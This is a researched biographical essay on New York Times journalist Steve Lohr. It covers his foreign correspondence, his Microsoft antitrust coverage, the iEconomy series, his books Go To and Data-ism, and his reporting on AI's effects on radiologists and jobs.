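# Steve Lohr: A Career Reporting on Technology and the Economy for The New York Times

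## From local reporter to the technology beat

Steve Lohr is an American journalist who joined The New York Times in 1979 and has covered technology, business and economics there since the early 1990s. He wrote *Go To* (2001), a history of computer programmers, and *Data-ism* (2015), about using very large data sets to make decisions. He was also on the Times team that won the 2013 Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting for articles on Apple and other technology companies.

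### First jobs

Lohr graduated from Columbia University's Graduate School of Journalism in 1975 and started work that year as a reporter on a local newspaper in New York State, probably the Binghamton Press, a daily in the city of Binghamton. Mesh's *Steve Lohr* gives that name, while *Lohr, Steve*, a biographical entry on Encyclopedia.com, has the "Bingham Press" of "Bingham, NY".

The other details of these years come from Mesh alone: a bachelor's degree in English and economics from Colgate University (1970 to 1974), two years at the Binghamton paper, and then two years as a department editor at the magazine Business Week (1977 to 1979). They need a better source, because Mesh sells software for managing contacts and its profile of Lohr looks like a program assembled it from other websites, with stray footnote numbers but no footnotes. The dates are at least consistent, since each job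 starts in the year the previous one ended, and the last ended in 1979, the year Lohr joined the Times. If the details are right, he was a business journalist before he was a foreign correspondent, and his later beat would have been partly a return to a subject he already knew.

### Ten years abroad

Lohr spent about a decade as a foreign correspondent for the Times in Tokyo, Manila and London. Short biographies by Edge, a website for essays and conversations on science and ideas, and in the Computer History Museum's *Steve Lohr* both give these cities and this length of time. Most of that decade must have been in the 1980s, given when he joined the paper and when he began covering technology.

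Two of Lohr's articles from 1985, for example, covered the war in the Philippines, where President Ferdinand Marcos, who had ruled since 1965, was fighting the New People's Army, the guerrilla force of the country's Communist Party. *A Selective, Annotated Bibliography on Philippine Insurgencies* (LePoer and Shaw, 1988) summarized both articles for a US government agency as part of a monthly survey of press coverage of the war.

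The first ran on May 13, 1985, under the headline "Quelling the Philippine Insurgency: No Easy Task", and dealt with Mindanao, the large southern island. The Philippine military estimated that the number of armed guerrillas in five provinces there had quadrupled, from 670 to 2,680, since General Jaime Echeverria took command of the anti-guerrilla forces in late 1983. In Davao, however, the government had regained 16 districts that communist village committees used to run. The most effective force had been a brigade of marines, whom residents respected for their discipline. But the authorities had failed to persuade residents to take up arms to defend themselves, so the marines could not yet leave.

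"Inside the Philippine Insurgency," in The New York Times Magazine of November 3, 1985, was a much longer piece. Lohr reported it partly from a guerrilla camp and interviewed rebel leaders and soldiers, Philippine officers and politicians, members of the opposition and Manila businessmen. They disagreed about how much of the country the rebels held. US officials estimated that the communists controlled 20 percent of villages. Marcos's supporters called this exaggerated, while Filipinos in rebel areas said the share was as high as 50 percent where they lived. The guerrillas extorted "taxes" and used coercion, but many people saw them as benevolent because they did community work that the government neglected. Rebel officials admitted to Lohr that they would struggle to win without artillery and other heavy weapons from abroad.

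Government readers judged the article differently. LePoer and Shaw found it "rambling" and stressed how much his interviewees differed. The U.S. Army War College's *The Communist Party of the Philippines (CPP) and the New People's Army* (1988), compiled by army reservists, found it interesting and attributed to Lohr himself a forecast that communism could soon bring the United States a "new Vietnam" in the Philippines. Lohr may have been reporting someone else's view, but the forecast did not come true. In February 1986 a popular uprising removed Marcos with little bloodshed, and the United States did not go to war there.

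In the autumn of 1985, though, the worry was common in Washington. Two days before the article appeared, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published a staff assessment, *The Philippines* (1985). It warned that democracy there would collapse without major reforms in the next two or three years, as LePoer and Shaw noted from the Times's coverage. Marcos put the rebel army at 9,000, while his acting armed forces chief put it at 12,500 and Pentagon officials at 16,500. But later that November, Anthony Spaeth wrote in The Asian Wall Street Journal that, according to foreign diplomats and Philippine officials in Manila, the "crisis" was taking place largely in the foreign press. Marcos's fall three months later counts against their view, although civilians and mutinous soldiers in the capital brought him down, not the guerrillas Lohr had visited.

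After his foreign postings and some short spells as an editor, Lohr moved to technology. Sources differ on when. The Times's own biography of him, which Simon & Schuster's *Steve Lohr* reproduces, gives the early 1990s, while Mesh gives 1995. Porchlight Books' *About Steve Lohr* says he has covered technology, business and economics for "more than twenty years". That biography is undated, but it mentions the 2013 Pulitzer and leaves out *Data-ism*, so it was probably written between the spring of 2013 and early 2015. That would put his start in 1994 at the latest. The early 1990s is therefore the better date, and it also comes from his employer.

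### The Microsoft case

The biggest story of his first decade on the beat was the antitrust case against Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran on the great majority of personal computers. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued the company in May 1998. Web browsers such as Netscape's threatened Windows because programs written to run in a browser could work on any operating system. The government charged that Microsoft had protected its monopoly by tying its own browser to Windows and by using restrictive contracts to keep computer makers and internet providers away from Netscape. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson agreed, and in June 2000 he ordered Microsoft split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software. The Decision Magazine's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* describes this as the last serious attempt at a court-ordered breakup before the recent cases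 against technology companies. In June 2001 an appeals court upheld the central finding, that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly, but threw out the breakup order. The Justice Department settled that November. Microsoft stayed whole, but it could not retaliate against computer makers that favored rival software, and it had to disclose technical information that other companies needed to make their products work with Windows.

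Lohr covered the case with his Times colleague Joel Brinkley, and they turned their reporting into a book, *U.S. v. Microsoft*, published by McGraw-Hill. The Encyclopedia.com entry, *Lohr, Steve*, dates it to 2001 and calls it Lohr's second book. Both points look wrong, since the entry lists reviews of it from as early as August 2000, more than a year before those of *Go To*. Brad Hooper, in the library magazine Booklist, praised its "penetrating analysis" and described the book as a consolidation of two years of coverage. David Rouse, also in Booklist, thought the reporters had won the confidence of the leading figures on both sides by being evenhanded.

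Several reviewers had reservations about the book's timing because it came out while an appeal could still overturn the judge's decision. Within a year, the order to break up Microsoft, the trial's most dramatic outcome, had been overturned. But the finding that Microsoft broke the law mostly survived, and the trial had been about the evidence for that finding. The book therefore holds up as an account of the trial, though it does not cover how the case ended.

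The reporting later became part of the case. The appeals court removed Jackson from further proceedings because he had given private interviews to journalists while the case was still before him, on condition that they hold back his remarks until he had ruled. Brinkley and Lohr, whose book relied on this kind of access, were among those journalists, and the judges cited their work in the opinion. The court directed its criticism at Jackson, who had a duty to keep silent.

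Lohr's biographies link this coverage to the Pulitzer Prizes. Edge describes him as "nominated" in 1998 for his Microsoft reporting, and *Lohr, Steve* lists him as a two-time nominee. The organizers of the prizes use that word only for finalists, the few entries that a jury picks for the board, and Lohr is not one of them. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for beat reporting in 1998 lists Jason DeParle, Laurie Garrett and Keith Bradsher. Lohr is also not listed that year for national reporting, explanatory reporting, investigative reporting or public service. The 1998 prizes were for work published in 1997, before the government's main suit, so the biographies might conceivably mean the 1999 awards. But the 1999 finalists in explanatory and national reporting were other people. Most likely, the Times entered his work, since newspapers choose their own entries and journalists often call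 an entry a nomination. An entry shows only that his editors thought well of the coverage.

In 2025, a quarter of a century after the trial, Lohr returned to its central question in a Times article called "What History Can Teach Us About Breaking Up Giant Companies". According to the summary in Prowly's *Steve Lohr*, a media database entry, the article started from the fact that federal courts were considering breakups for the first time since the Microsoft case, and that the tactic went back to Standard Oil. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's oil trust, in 1911. The other famous precedent is AT&T, which gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 under a settlement with the government. Microsoft differs from both because a judge ordered its breakup but it never happened.

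*Why Google's Monopoly Is Outlasting Rockefeller's* (Authers, 2025) recounts that Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google was an illegal monopolist, and that the company could be broken up, as Standard Oil and AT&T had been. In one article, Lohr asked whether forcing Google to share its data would fix the monopoly. In September 2025 Mehta decided against a breakup and in favor of some data sharing, and the headline of Lohr's piece on the ruling ended "Play Nice, but Play On". The outcome was close to that of the Microsoft case in 2001, when the court also found a monopoly but left the company in one piece and regulated its behavior. Lohr had sat through that case and was well placed to see the similarity. In 2025 he also wrote the obituary of William Neukom, the lawyer who had led Microsoft's defense. According to the summary line in Prowly, the company lost "in a landmark decision" but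 emerged intact.

### The iEconomy series

Between those two rounds of antitrust reporting, in 2012, the Times ran "The iEconomy", the series that won the Pulitzer. It used Apple, then the most admired company in the industry, to examine how technology businesses were changing the world economy. Charles Duhigg and Keith Bradsher wrote the first article, which appeared on January 21. The extract in The Pulitzer Prizes' *How Apple Makes iPhones* opens at a dinner in California in February 2011, where President Barack Obama asked Apple's Steve Jobs what it would take to make iPhones in the United States. Jobs replied that the work was not coming back, according to another guest. In 2011 Apple sold 70 million iPhones, 30 million iPads and 59 million other products, nearly all of them made overseas.

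Elmer-DeWitt (2013), in *'The New York Times' Gets Its Pulitzer for Picking on Apple*, lists seven main articles in the series. After the one on lost American jobs, the others covered working conditions in the Chinese factories that made iPads, how Apple avoided taxes, the low pay of its store staff, patents, the difficulty of making a living by writing apps, and signs of change in the Chinese factories at the end of the year.

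Lohr wrote the article on patents with Duhigg, and it ran in October 2012. A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time. Duhigg and Lohr described how technology companies had come to use patents to sue competitors or frighten them off. Their main example was Vlingo, a small speech-recognition company that a larger rival, Nuance, had sued. Vlingo won the first case, but the cost of fighting left it so weak that it sold itself to Nuance. The reporters also cited a Stanford University estimate that the smartphone industry had spent as much as $20 billion in two years on patent lawsuits and purchases. Of all the parts of the series, this was the closest to Lohr's older subject of how a big company can hold off a small one with something other than a better product.

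The prize went to the staff of the Times, and the official record lists no individual winners. The Pulitzer Prizes honored the paper for a "penetrating look into business practices by Apple and other technology companies" that showed "the darker side of a changing global economy" for workers and consumers. The reporters in the photograph of the award are Duhigg, Bradsher and David Barboza. Lohr shared the byline on one of the seven main articles, so his Times biography is accurate in saying he was "part of the team", but calling him a "Pulitzer winner" without that context would overstate his role.

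Elmer-DeWitt, who covered Apple for Fortune, didn't think the series deserved the prize. He had predicted in January 2012 that the Times was "going for a Pulitzer", and he repeated his complaint when it won. He wrote that every major American electronics company had its products assembled in the same conditions or worse, and that Apple's competitors also avoided taxes and used patents as weapons. He thought the paper chose Apple because Apple draws readers. Engadget's *NYT wins Pulitzer for Apple 'iEconomy' investigations* (2013) mentions the same criticism.

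He has a point about emphasis, since four of the seven headlines name Apple or one of its products. But the Times acknowledged in its article on iPad factories that investigators had found bleak conditions at plants supplying Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Sony and others. The fact that other companies did the same things also doesn't make a report about Apple false. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, objected instead to the suggestion that Apple did not care about the workers in its supply chain, which he called "patently false and offensive". His reply defended the company's motives but did not refute the reported conditions in the factories.

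The series' effect is harder to judge. Engadget credits it with changes in the Chinese factories that made Apple's products. Elmer-DeWitt thought it self-serving of the Times to hint at this in the last article, because Apple was already acting. The dates give him some support, since Apple joined the Fair Labor Association, which inspects factories for its members, on January 13, 2012, eight days before the first article appeared. But the reporters had been working for months by then, and public attention can speed up a reform already under way.

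## The books on programmers and on big data

Lohr wrote two books on his own. *Go To* covers half a century of programming, and *Data-ism* is about a change in business and medicine that he thought had only begun. Both explain a technical subject to outsiders, mostly through stories about the people who work in it.

### *Go To* and the history of programming

*Go To* is named after a basic programming command that makes a computer jump to another point in its instructions. In the opening chapter, reproduced by Barnes & Noble, Lohr argues that much of the history of programming is an effort to "extend the franchise" by making programming possible for more people. Early programmers had to describe a problem in the machine's terms, and later advances let them use terms closer to their own. The British edition's blurb, on Wob's site, describes these advances as moving the interaction away from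 the machine and closer to what ordinary people can understand.

Lohr begins with ENIAC, a computer built at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1940s to calculate the paths of artillery shells. It had no software, so a handful of young women with mathematical skills prepared it for each new problem by plugging in wires and setting switches, which could take weeks. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann described a computer that would store its instructions along with its data. This did away with the rewiring, but Lohr thinks the more fundamental change was that one program could write or change another, because instructions were stored like data. People could then write in a language that suited them and have a program translate it into the 1s and 0s that the machine uses.

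Fortran, which IBM presented in 1957, was the first widely important language of this kind. Before Fortran, professional programmers wrote either in binary or in an assembly language, which replaced the 1s and 0s with abbreviations, perhaps LD for "load" and MPY for "multiply", followed by the number of a location in the computer's memory. The abbreviations were easier to remember, but each line still stood for one machine instruction, and each assembly language worked on only one kind of computer. To multiply two numbers, add a third and save the result, a programmer had to write about four instructions and remember where each number was stored. In Fortran, the same calculation takes one line: A = B*C + D. Lohr also told Fortran's story in a Times article, *Pioneers of the 'Fortran' Programming Language* (2001), a few months before the book came out.

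The computers also made programming harder. John Backus recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that they had no built-in way to do floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers, so programmers had to make up for it in their code. Backus worked at IBM, and in late 1953 he asked his boss to let him look for a better way to program. His team grew to ten people, including a crystallographer, a chess wizard and Lois Haibt, who had just graduated from Vassar College. They worked at desks side by side in one room, often at night because that was when they could get time on the computer.

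The language they designed looked like the algebra that scientists and engineers already used. The harder part was the compiler, the program that translates Fortran into binary. Computer time was very expensive, so a compiler that produced slow programs would have cost more than it saved, and most of the industry thought no compiler could match a skilled programmer. IBM tested this in public at a conference in Los Angeles in February 1957. It had asked customers for real problems, such as calculating the flow of air over a jet wing, and had each one programmed by hand and in Fortran. The Fortran programs ran about as fast as the hand-written ones, and professionals could write them about five times faster. IBM had reason to make the demonstration look good, but the problems came from customers.

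Fortran also let scientists and engineers program after some training, without a specialist to translate for them. Ken Thompson, who created the Unix operating system at Bell Laboratories in 1969, told Lohr that 95 percent of early programmers would never have programmed without Fortran, though this was a guess rather than a count.

Cobol did the same for business. A committee created it in 1959, after Grace Hopper, a naval officer and computing pioneer, had worked on a language called FlowMatic. Kutler (2001), reviewing the book for Institutional Investor, notes that programmers were still arguing over how much credit she deserved and that Lohr "lets them vent". Hopper said she would accept "grandmother of Cobol" as an epitaph.

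Charles Simonyi's career extends the thesis to people who use programs but don't write them. Simonyi taught himself to program in Budapest in the 1960s on a Soviet computer, almost entirely in machine code. In the 1970s, at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, he was the main developer of Bravo, a writing program that showed a page on the screen as it would look in print. Writers using earlier programs had to imagine the result. In 1980 he went unannounced to Microsoft, which then had 40 employees, and later developed Bravo's ideas into Microsoft Word.

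Lohr admits that programming had not opened up to everyone. By 2001 millions of people could make a web page or a financial model in a spreadsheet, but more serious programming was still "a fairly elite activity". Donald Knuth, a Stanford computer scientist, told him that perhaps two percent of undergraduates have the mental quirks that make a good programmer. Knuth's figure is an impression from years of teaching, but Lohr takes up the idea and says that his book is about a few people with those quirks. This fits awkwardly with the book's thesis, because Fortran freed people from having to know the machine, but if Knuth was right, the main obstacle was lacking the right way of thinking, and an easier language would only help so much.

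### Reviews of *Go To*

Most reviewers liked the book. *Lohr, Steve* quotes Kirkus Reviews, which found it "clear and colorful", and Mark Williams of the magazine Red Herring, who called it "a solid, informative read". Rachel Singer Gordon was less impressed in Library Journal but thought its coverage of "unsung but pivotal programmers" was part of its appeal.

Kutler admired Lohr's one-page explanation of what a Fortran program looks like and how it becomes binary, but found the emphasis on personality "oversold". He wrote that nearly every main character comes across as a driven genius. Publishers Weekly, by contrast, found *GO TO* "frustratingly short on characterization". Its review is unreliable on technical matters, though. It calls Fortran an assembly language, which is what Fortran was meant to replace, and credits John McCarthy with starting Cobol. McCarthy, a founder of artificial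 intelligence research, created a different language, Lisp.

Richard Forsyth, a computing lecturer at the University of Luton, enjoyed the book but grew tired of its "procession of brilliant bearded blokes". He complained in *Bearded heroes and their all-night antics* (Times Higher Education, 2002) that women get very little space and that almost all the heroes live in the United States. A handful are European and none are Asian. Forsyth found this disappointing in a writer who had been a correspondent in Tokyo and Manila, especially as Japan had produced much of the best games software.

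The opening chapter covers women better than Forsyth's review suggests. It describes the women who programmed ENIAC and quotes one of them, Jean Bartik, as well as Hopper and Haibt. But all of these women started in the 1940s and 1950s, when programming had little prestige, so Forsyth could be right about the rest of the book. Lohr's own figures partly justify the book's focus on America. In 1957 the United States had an estimated 15,000 professional programmers, about 80 percent of the world's total, so a history of that decade will be mostly American. That justification is weaker for later decades, since Lohr counts nearly nine million programmers worldwide at the time of writing. He calls his history "representative", though "by no means definitive".

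Forsyth also wrote that Backus needed "the best part of seven years" to produce Fortran, often against open hostility from IBM. Lohr wrote in the Times that the work took nearly three years, with light management and no formal budget. The dates support Lohr, since Backus wrote to his boss in late 1953 and IBM showed the result in early 1957.

### *Data-ism* and how data changes a decision

David Brooks, a Times columnist, used the word "data-ism" before Lohr did, in February 2013, for what he called the rising philosophy of the day. He thought data could correct people's biases and reveal patterns in behavior they had not noticed. Lohr uses the word in a similar sense. The jacket copy of *Data-ism* describes big data as the vehicle for "a point of view, or philosophy" about how people will, and perhaps should, make decisions. getAbstract's summary of the book for business readers defines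 the term as the view that people and organizations should base decisions on data instead of intuition, tradition or experience.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari later gave the word a much broader meaning in *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016. Lohr writes mostly about management, while Harari's dataism is an emerging ideology, or even a religion, in which the universe consists of flows of data and the value of anything depends on what it contributes to processing them. A shopkeeper who checks last month's sales before ordering stock is practicing Lohr's data-ism without believing any of this. Harari also predicts that people will eventually let algorithms make their most important choices, such as whom to marry, though he has doubts about dataism himself.

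Lohr's *Data-ism* starts in the intensive-care unit at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta (Publishers Weekly, 2015). A typical 20-bed unit produces an estimated 160,000 data points a second from measurements such as heart activity, breathing, brain waves and blood pressure. Doctors and nurses normally watch these on bedside screens and judge what matters. Emory University (2013) describes a system that searches the measurements for possible early signs of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), heart failure or pneumonia, then alerts the staff, who decide what to do. The hope is to treat patients before the danger is obvious at the bedside.

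Published figures for the amount of data vary widely. Lohr's estimate works out to 8,000 data points per bed per second. Emory University's announcement gives more than 100,000 per patient, Claims Journal (2013) more than 1,000 and Emory Medicine more than 2,000. The figures may measure different things, such as what the monitors produce and what the software can analyze, but even the lowest is far more than a nurse could follow. In a passage that readers copied into Goodreads' *Data-ism Quotes*, Lohr also cites Emory research that staff make about 100 decisions a day per patient, "or more than 9.3 million" a year in an intensive-care unit. The yearly figure looks like a mistake, since 100 decisions a day for each of 20 patients is only 730,000 a year.

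A bigger problem is that Emory's system was still in the research phase in 2013, and the university announced its goals but no results for patients. Too many alerts can also be dangerous. Claims Journal reported that "alarm fatigue", when staff stop noticing alarms because so many go off, had played a part in at least 80 deaths in US hospitals over three and a half years. A system like Emory's would need to give fewer, better and earlier warnings.

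McKesson, a medicine distributor, is the strongest of the book's main examples. It ships about 240 million pills a day to 26,000 locations, from neighborhood pharmacies to Walmart, on very thin profit margins. Scanners and sensors recorded where products were and how they moved, and software searched the records for ways to save time and money. McKesson then cut the stock in its network at any one time by $1 billion. Donald Walker, a senior executive, called this "making the invisible visible". The cut freed up that money only once, rather than adding $1 billion to profit each year. McKesson had also been pursuing efficiency for decades, so it is hard to know how much of the saving came from the new methods.

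Lohr uses Jeffrey Hammerbacher's career to show how these methods spread from one industry to another. In an excerpt that the Times published as *On the Case at Mount Sinai, It's Dr. Data* (2015), Hammerbacher designs trading models at the bank Bear Stearns, starts the data team at Facebook, helps found the software company Cloudera and then moves to the Mount Sinai medical school in New York. Eric Schadt, who recruited him, wanted to turn medicine into an information science and find better treatments for cancer, Alzheimer's and diabetes. Hammerbacher said their work could change how doctors treat patients "in two or three years". A hospital blogger replied in *Will these truths be handed down from Mt. Sinai?* (2015) that the only thing missing was modesty. The doubt was reasonable, because researchers still have to test new treatments on patients, which is slow.

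The book presents IBM as a company staking its future on data science. getAbstract's summary places it among former giants that nearly failed and were coming back, and traces the idea of "business intelligence" to Hans Peter Luhn, who worked at IBM in the 1950s. An endorsement in BookCurl's *Data-ism* names IBM's Michael Haydock as one of the people Lohr profiles. IBM also supplied software for the Emory project. IBM's investment shows that it expected to sell a lot of these tools, but it is weaker evidence than McKesson's that the tools lead to better decisions.

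Lohr generalizes from such cases in *Data Capitalism*, a Porchlight Books essay on the theme of the book's last chapter. He argues that companies have long run themselves on financial results, which mostly describe the past few months. Data from outside the company can show what is happening now and what may come next, so he predicts that "financial capitalism will give way to data capitalism". He expects managers, more than data scientists, to determine how fast this happens, and warns that it could be slow, because many 1990s predictions about the internet came true about a decade late.

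Will Oremus argued in Slate, in an article that Low (2017) reposted, that the term "big data" had gone out of fashion even though data played a much larger role in people's lives. He thought big data had disappointed people partly because the data they have is usually only a proxy for what they want to know.

### The limits Lohr sets

Lohr had made nearly the same point. He calls the general direction of data-ism seemingly "unassailable", but warns that people may measure what is easy to measure instead of what matters. He spent much of 2015 speaking about the book. Network Science Institute's *Data-ism* (2015) lists a September talk with the subtitle "Where it Shines, Where it Stumbles". He gave his fullest account of data-ism's limits in a speech in Stamford, Connecticut, that November, published as *Civility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

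One of his examples there is Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch to redesign their jobs. Lohr considers Taylorism a good idea that went too far by pursuing only labor efficiency. He also cites body counts in the Vietnam War and crime statistics in some police departments, where people manipulated the numbers to reach their targets. Lohr blames misuse rather than the technology. But this pattern is so common when organizations judge people by a number that social scientists have a name for it, Campbell's law, and data-ism encourages organizations to judge by numbers more often. Measuring several things at once, as Lohr suggests, should help, although people can manipulate several numbers too.

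Lohr uses Steve Jobs as his example of what numbers leave out. When an editor at the Times asked how much market research had gone into the iPad, Jobs answered, "None." Lohr argues that this kind of intuition combines a great deal of experience that is hard to quantify. In the essay he adds "or at least not yet", which weakens his argument considerably because it implies that intuition is needed only until measurements improve. Choosing Jobs also favors his argument, since many executives have trusted their taste and failed.

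Mistaken predictions worry Lohr most when they affect individuals. When an advertising algorithm is wrong, someone just sees the wrong ad, but lenders had begun to judge borrowers by their social network connections and even by how they filled out online forms. Rajeev Date, a former consumer-protection official who invested in such lenders, found it "disquieting" that people would not know the reasons for decisions about them. Lohr's April 2015 Times article *If Algorithms Know All, How Much Should Humans Help?* reported that civil rights groups were examining these uses and that researchers had started to study "algorithmic accountability".

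In *Big Data and The Great A.I. Awakening*, Lohr told Zicari (2016) that "better on average isn't good enough" for decisions such as lending. Software that reduces a bank's losses may still lead it to reject people who would have repaid. Lohr wanted tools that could explain how an algorithm reached its result, and a "human in the loop" for most decisions of this kind. The second proposal depends on the first, because a loan officer who can't see the reasons for a score has little basis for overruling it.

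In the Stamford speech, Lohr advised, "Be guided by the technology, not ruled by it." Debban (2015), in *Steve Lohr Discusses Data-ism, The Next Phase for Big Data*, reported almost the same words from an online talk that August. This advice is easy to follow at Emory, where a doctor sees the warning and then decides. A lender that profits from automating decisions has less reason to pay someone to review them, so in that case the advice must be backed by rules. Lohr accepted this and said the answer would include laws as well as better tools.

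### Did the book miss the social side?

Charles Seife, who reviewed *Data-ism* with two other books for the journal Nature, thought Lohr had missed the main story. In *Big Data*, Seife (2015) argued that big data is more fundamentally a social revolution than a revolution in business or research. People now use computers to talk to friends, drive, read and visit the doctor, and those computers record what they do. He preferred *Data and Goliath*, in which the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that these incidental records are making privacy obsolete.

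The tenth of eleven chapters in Lohr's *Data-ism* is called "The prying eyes of big data", according to Schlow Library's contents list. According to *Dataism* (2015), a review on a personal blog, the book discusses surveillance and how data sorts people into "ever smaller boxes" that limit their choices. The reviewer still considered the book relatively optimistic, and was much gloomier than Lohr about where the technology would lead.

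Still, Seife complained that Lohr does not really grapple with the social change, and one chapter near the end does not answer that complaint. In the essay on data capitalism, Lohr mentions privacy and surveillance briefly, calls them "management challenges" and concludes that the risks "seem manageable". By the Stamford speech he was calling the threat to privacy "real, and troubling", but he expected society to adjust as it had before. When Kodak's handheld camera made it easy to photograph strangers, people called its users "camera fiends", and then got used to them. When governments and companies built databases on mainframe computers in the 1960s, lawmakers restricted what they could collect and how they could use it.

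The camera is a weak comparison because a snapshot records one moment, whereas the danger Seife describes comes from combining thousands of records that are harmless on their own. People can also see a camera more easily than they can see a company merging its files on them. The mainframe laws are a better precedent because they dealt with stored records, though Seife dismissed efforts to regulate personal data as "half-hearted (and doomed)". His evidence that people had stopped caring about privacy was thin. He cited a 50 percent fall in interest on Google Trends, which tracks what people search for rather than what they value. But he was right about the book's emphasis. Its main cases are about organizations that want to make better decisions, and it offers less to the people whose data they use.

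## Reporting on AI and work, and his present role

*Data-ism* was mostly about managers, but much of Lohr's later reporting is about the people they employ. It examines how a technology affects jobs, wages and productivity once ordinary organizations use it. Automation, in which machines take over people's tasks, can eliminate jobs, while augmentation, in which machines help people do their tasks better or faster, may preserve them. Most technologies do some of both, so Lohr examines their effects in particular workplaces. "Greetings from the real economy," he began one piece listed by the Markle Foundation, which promotes hiring people for their skills instead of their degrees.

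### Wages and degrees before ChatGPT

In November 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, Lohr reported on a 92-page study of work and intelligent machines by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Don't Fear the Robots* (Jenkins, 2020) summarizes his article in Spanish. The researchers expected AI and robots to change work gradually, and expected industrialized countries to have more job openings than workers over the next two decades. Robots were still clumsy. One machine could box doughnuts but could not handle anything else. Robots were also expensive and hard to run for manufacturers with fewer than 500 employees, which make up 98 percent of American manufacturing companies and provide 43 percent of the industry's jobs.

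The study's findings on wages were gloomier. Real pay for men without a four-year degree had fallen 10 to 20 percent from its peak in 1980. David Autor, an MIT economist and co-author, blamed American institutions more than technology, because other countries with similar technology did not have the same inequality. This is a good argument that technology was not the only cause, though technology could still have put pressure on wages that weak institutions failed to offset. The researchers wanted a higher minimum wage, bargaining rights for freelancers and domestic workers, and an end to tax rules that favor spending on machines over spending on workers. Lohr thought it significant that an institution like MIT was asking for such changes.

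Lohr wrote several articles about how the roughly two thirds of American workers without a four-year degree might get better jobs. Workforce experts wanted employers to drop the degree requirement for some positions, which they saw as key to increasing diversity and reducing inequality. One article begins with Rachelle Katchenago of Menasha, Wisconsin, who lost her contract job at a call center after the pandemic lockdowns began. The MIT article described some ways to move into better jobs, such as Google's online certificates, which take three to six months, and training in mechatronics, the mix of mechanical, electronic and digital skills needed to maintain modern machinery. Mechatronics experts earned about $80,000 a year. But a short course in digital skills helps only if employers are hiring beginners, and by 2025 Lohr was reporting that technology companies were hiring far fewer of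 them.

### The radiologists at the Mayo Clinic

For *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025), Lohr went to the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, to see how a 2016 prediction about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, had turned out. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, had said that people should "stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years.

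The clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. It also used more than 250 AI models, with radiology and cardiology the heaviest users. Hinton's warning had prompted the radiology department to invest in the technology, and the department now had a 40-person AI team.

One of the team's tools measures kidney volume. When a kidney has cysts and is growing, its size can predict a loss of function before blood tests reveal it. Theodora Potretzke, a radiologist, used to measure the volume largely by hand, with something like an on-screen ruler and some guesswork, and the results varied. She helped design and test a program that fully automates the measurement at a click, which saves her 15 to 30 minutes per examination. Potretzke still decides what the result means for the patient, and she told Lohr she was not ready to give up "interpretive conclusions" to the technology.

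Charles Kahn, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Lohr that most radiology tools of this kind look for only one thing. Radiologists also advise surgeons, talk to patients, write reports and read medical records. Autor said that people who predict job losses often underestimate how complex the work is. Some of Mayo's models do things that no radiologist could, so they don't take over anyone's task. One predicts from an electrocardiogram which patients are likely to develop a heart-rhythm disorder. Another, still a research project, looks for pancreatic cancer up to two years before doctors would normally diagnose it.

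Lohr concluded that AI was so far making radiologists more efficient and extending their abilities rather than taking anyone's job. Hinton replied by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most images together within a few years.

That is a fair description of where the technology was going, but it does not justify the original advice, which was about how many doctors to train. Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, writes in *Premature Autopsy* that Hinton had also said "we've got plenty of radiologists already". In 2020 graduates of American medical schools filled only 41 percent of the country's radiology training places, and Wachter thinks students avoided the field as too risky. The United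 States now has a shortage of radiologists.

Some of Lohr's evidence is weak too. He cites an American College of Radiology study that projected a growing workforce through 2055. Stempniak, in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, gives the increase as 26 percent over 30 years, which is less than 1 percent a year, and describes it as a forecast of supply. Since the forecast doesn't measure how many radiologists hospitals will need, Mayo's actual hiring is better evidence of demand.

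Mayo is also an unusual hospital, since few others can afford an AI team of 40. Wachter reports that most radiologists don't find that current AI tools make them more efficient, except for tools that screen for a single disease. Hospitals often have to buy each tool separately, for up to tens of thousands of dollars a year. In a study of 6,726 radiologists in China, those who used AI had a burnout rate 20 percent higher than those who did not, although burned-out radiologists may have been more likely to turn to AI. So AI may help radiologists less at other hospitals than it did at Mayo, but tools that help so little are also unlikely to replace them soon.

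### Fewer readings, more cancers found

In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial in The Lancet, as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, as Wachter explains, software looked at each scan first. One radiologist then signed off on scans that seemed benign, and two read any that looked suspicious.

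Radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for those working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

These results support Lohr's view that AI makes radiologists better at their work, but AI also reduced the amount of work. Interim results from about 80,000 of the women showed nearly 37,000 fewer readings, a 44 percent reduction. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the AI did not take over the job, but it made most second readings unnecessary. At that rate, the same staff could screen about 79 percent more women. If screening grows by less than that, clinics will need fewer hours of radiologists' time for it.

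The effect on American jobs would probably be smaller, because in the United States one radiologist usually reads a mammogram and there is no second reading to cut. Hospitals that are short of radiologists are also likely to use the saved time on other scans. Wachter suspects that medicine will eventually need fewer radiologists than it has now, or the same number to interpret far more images, but he expects this to take several decades. Lohr allows for that outcome by writing "so far", a qualification missing from the print headline, "A.I. Gives Help, Not Pink Slips, To Radiologists".

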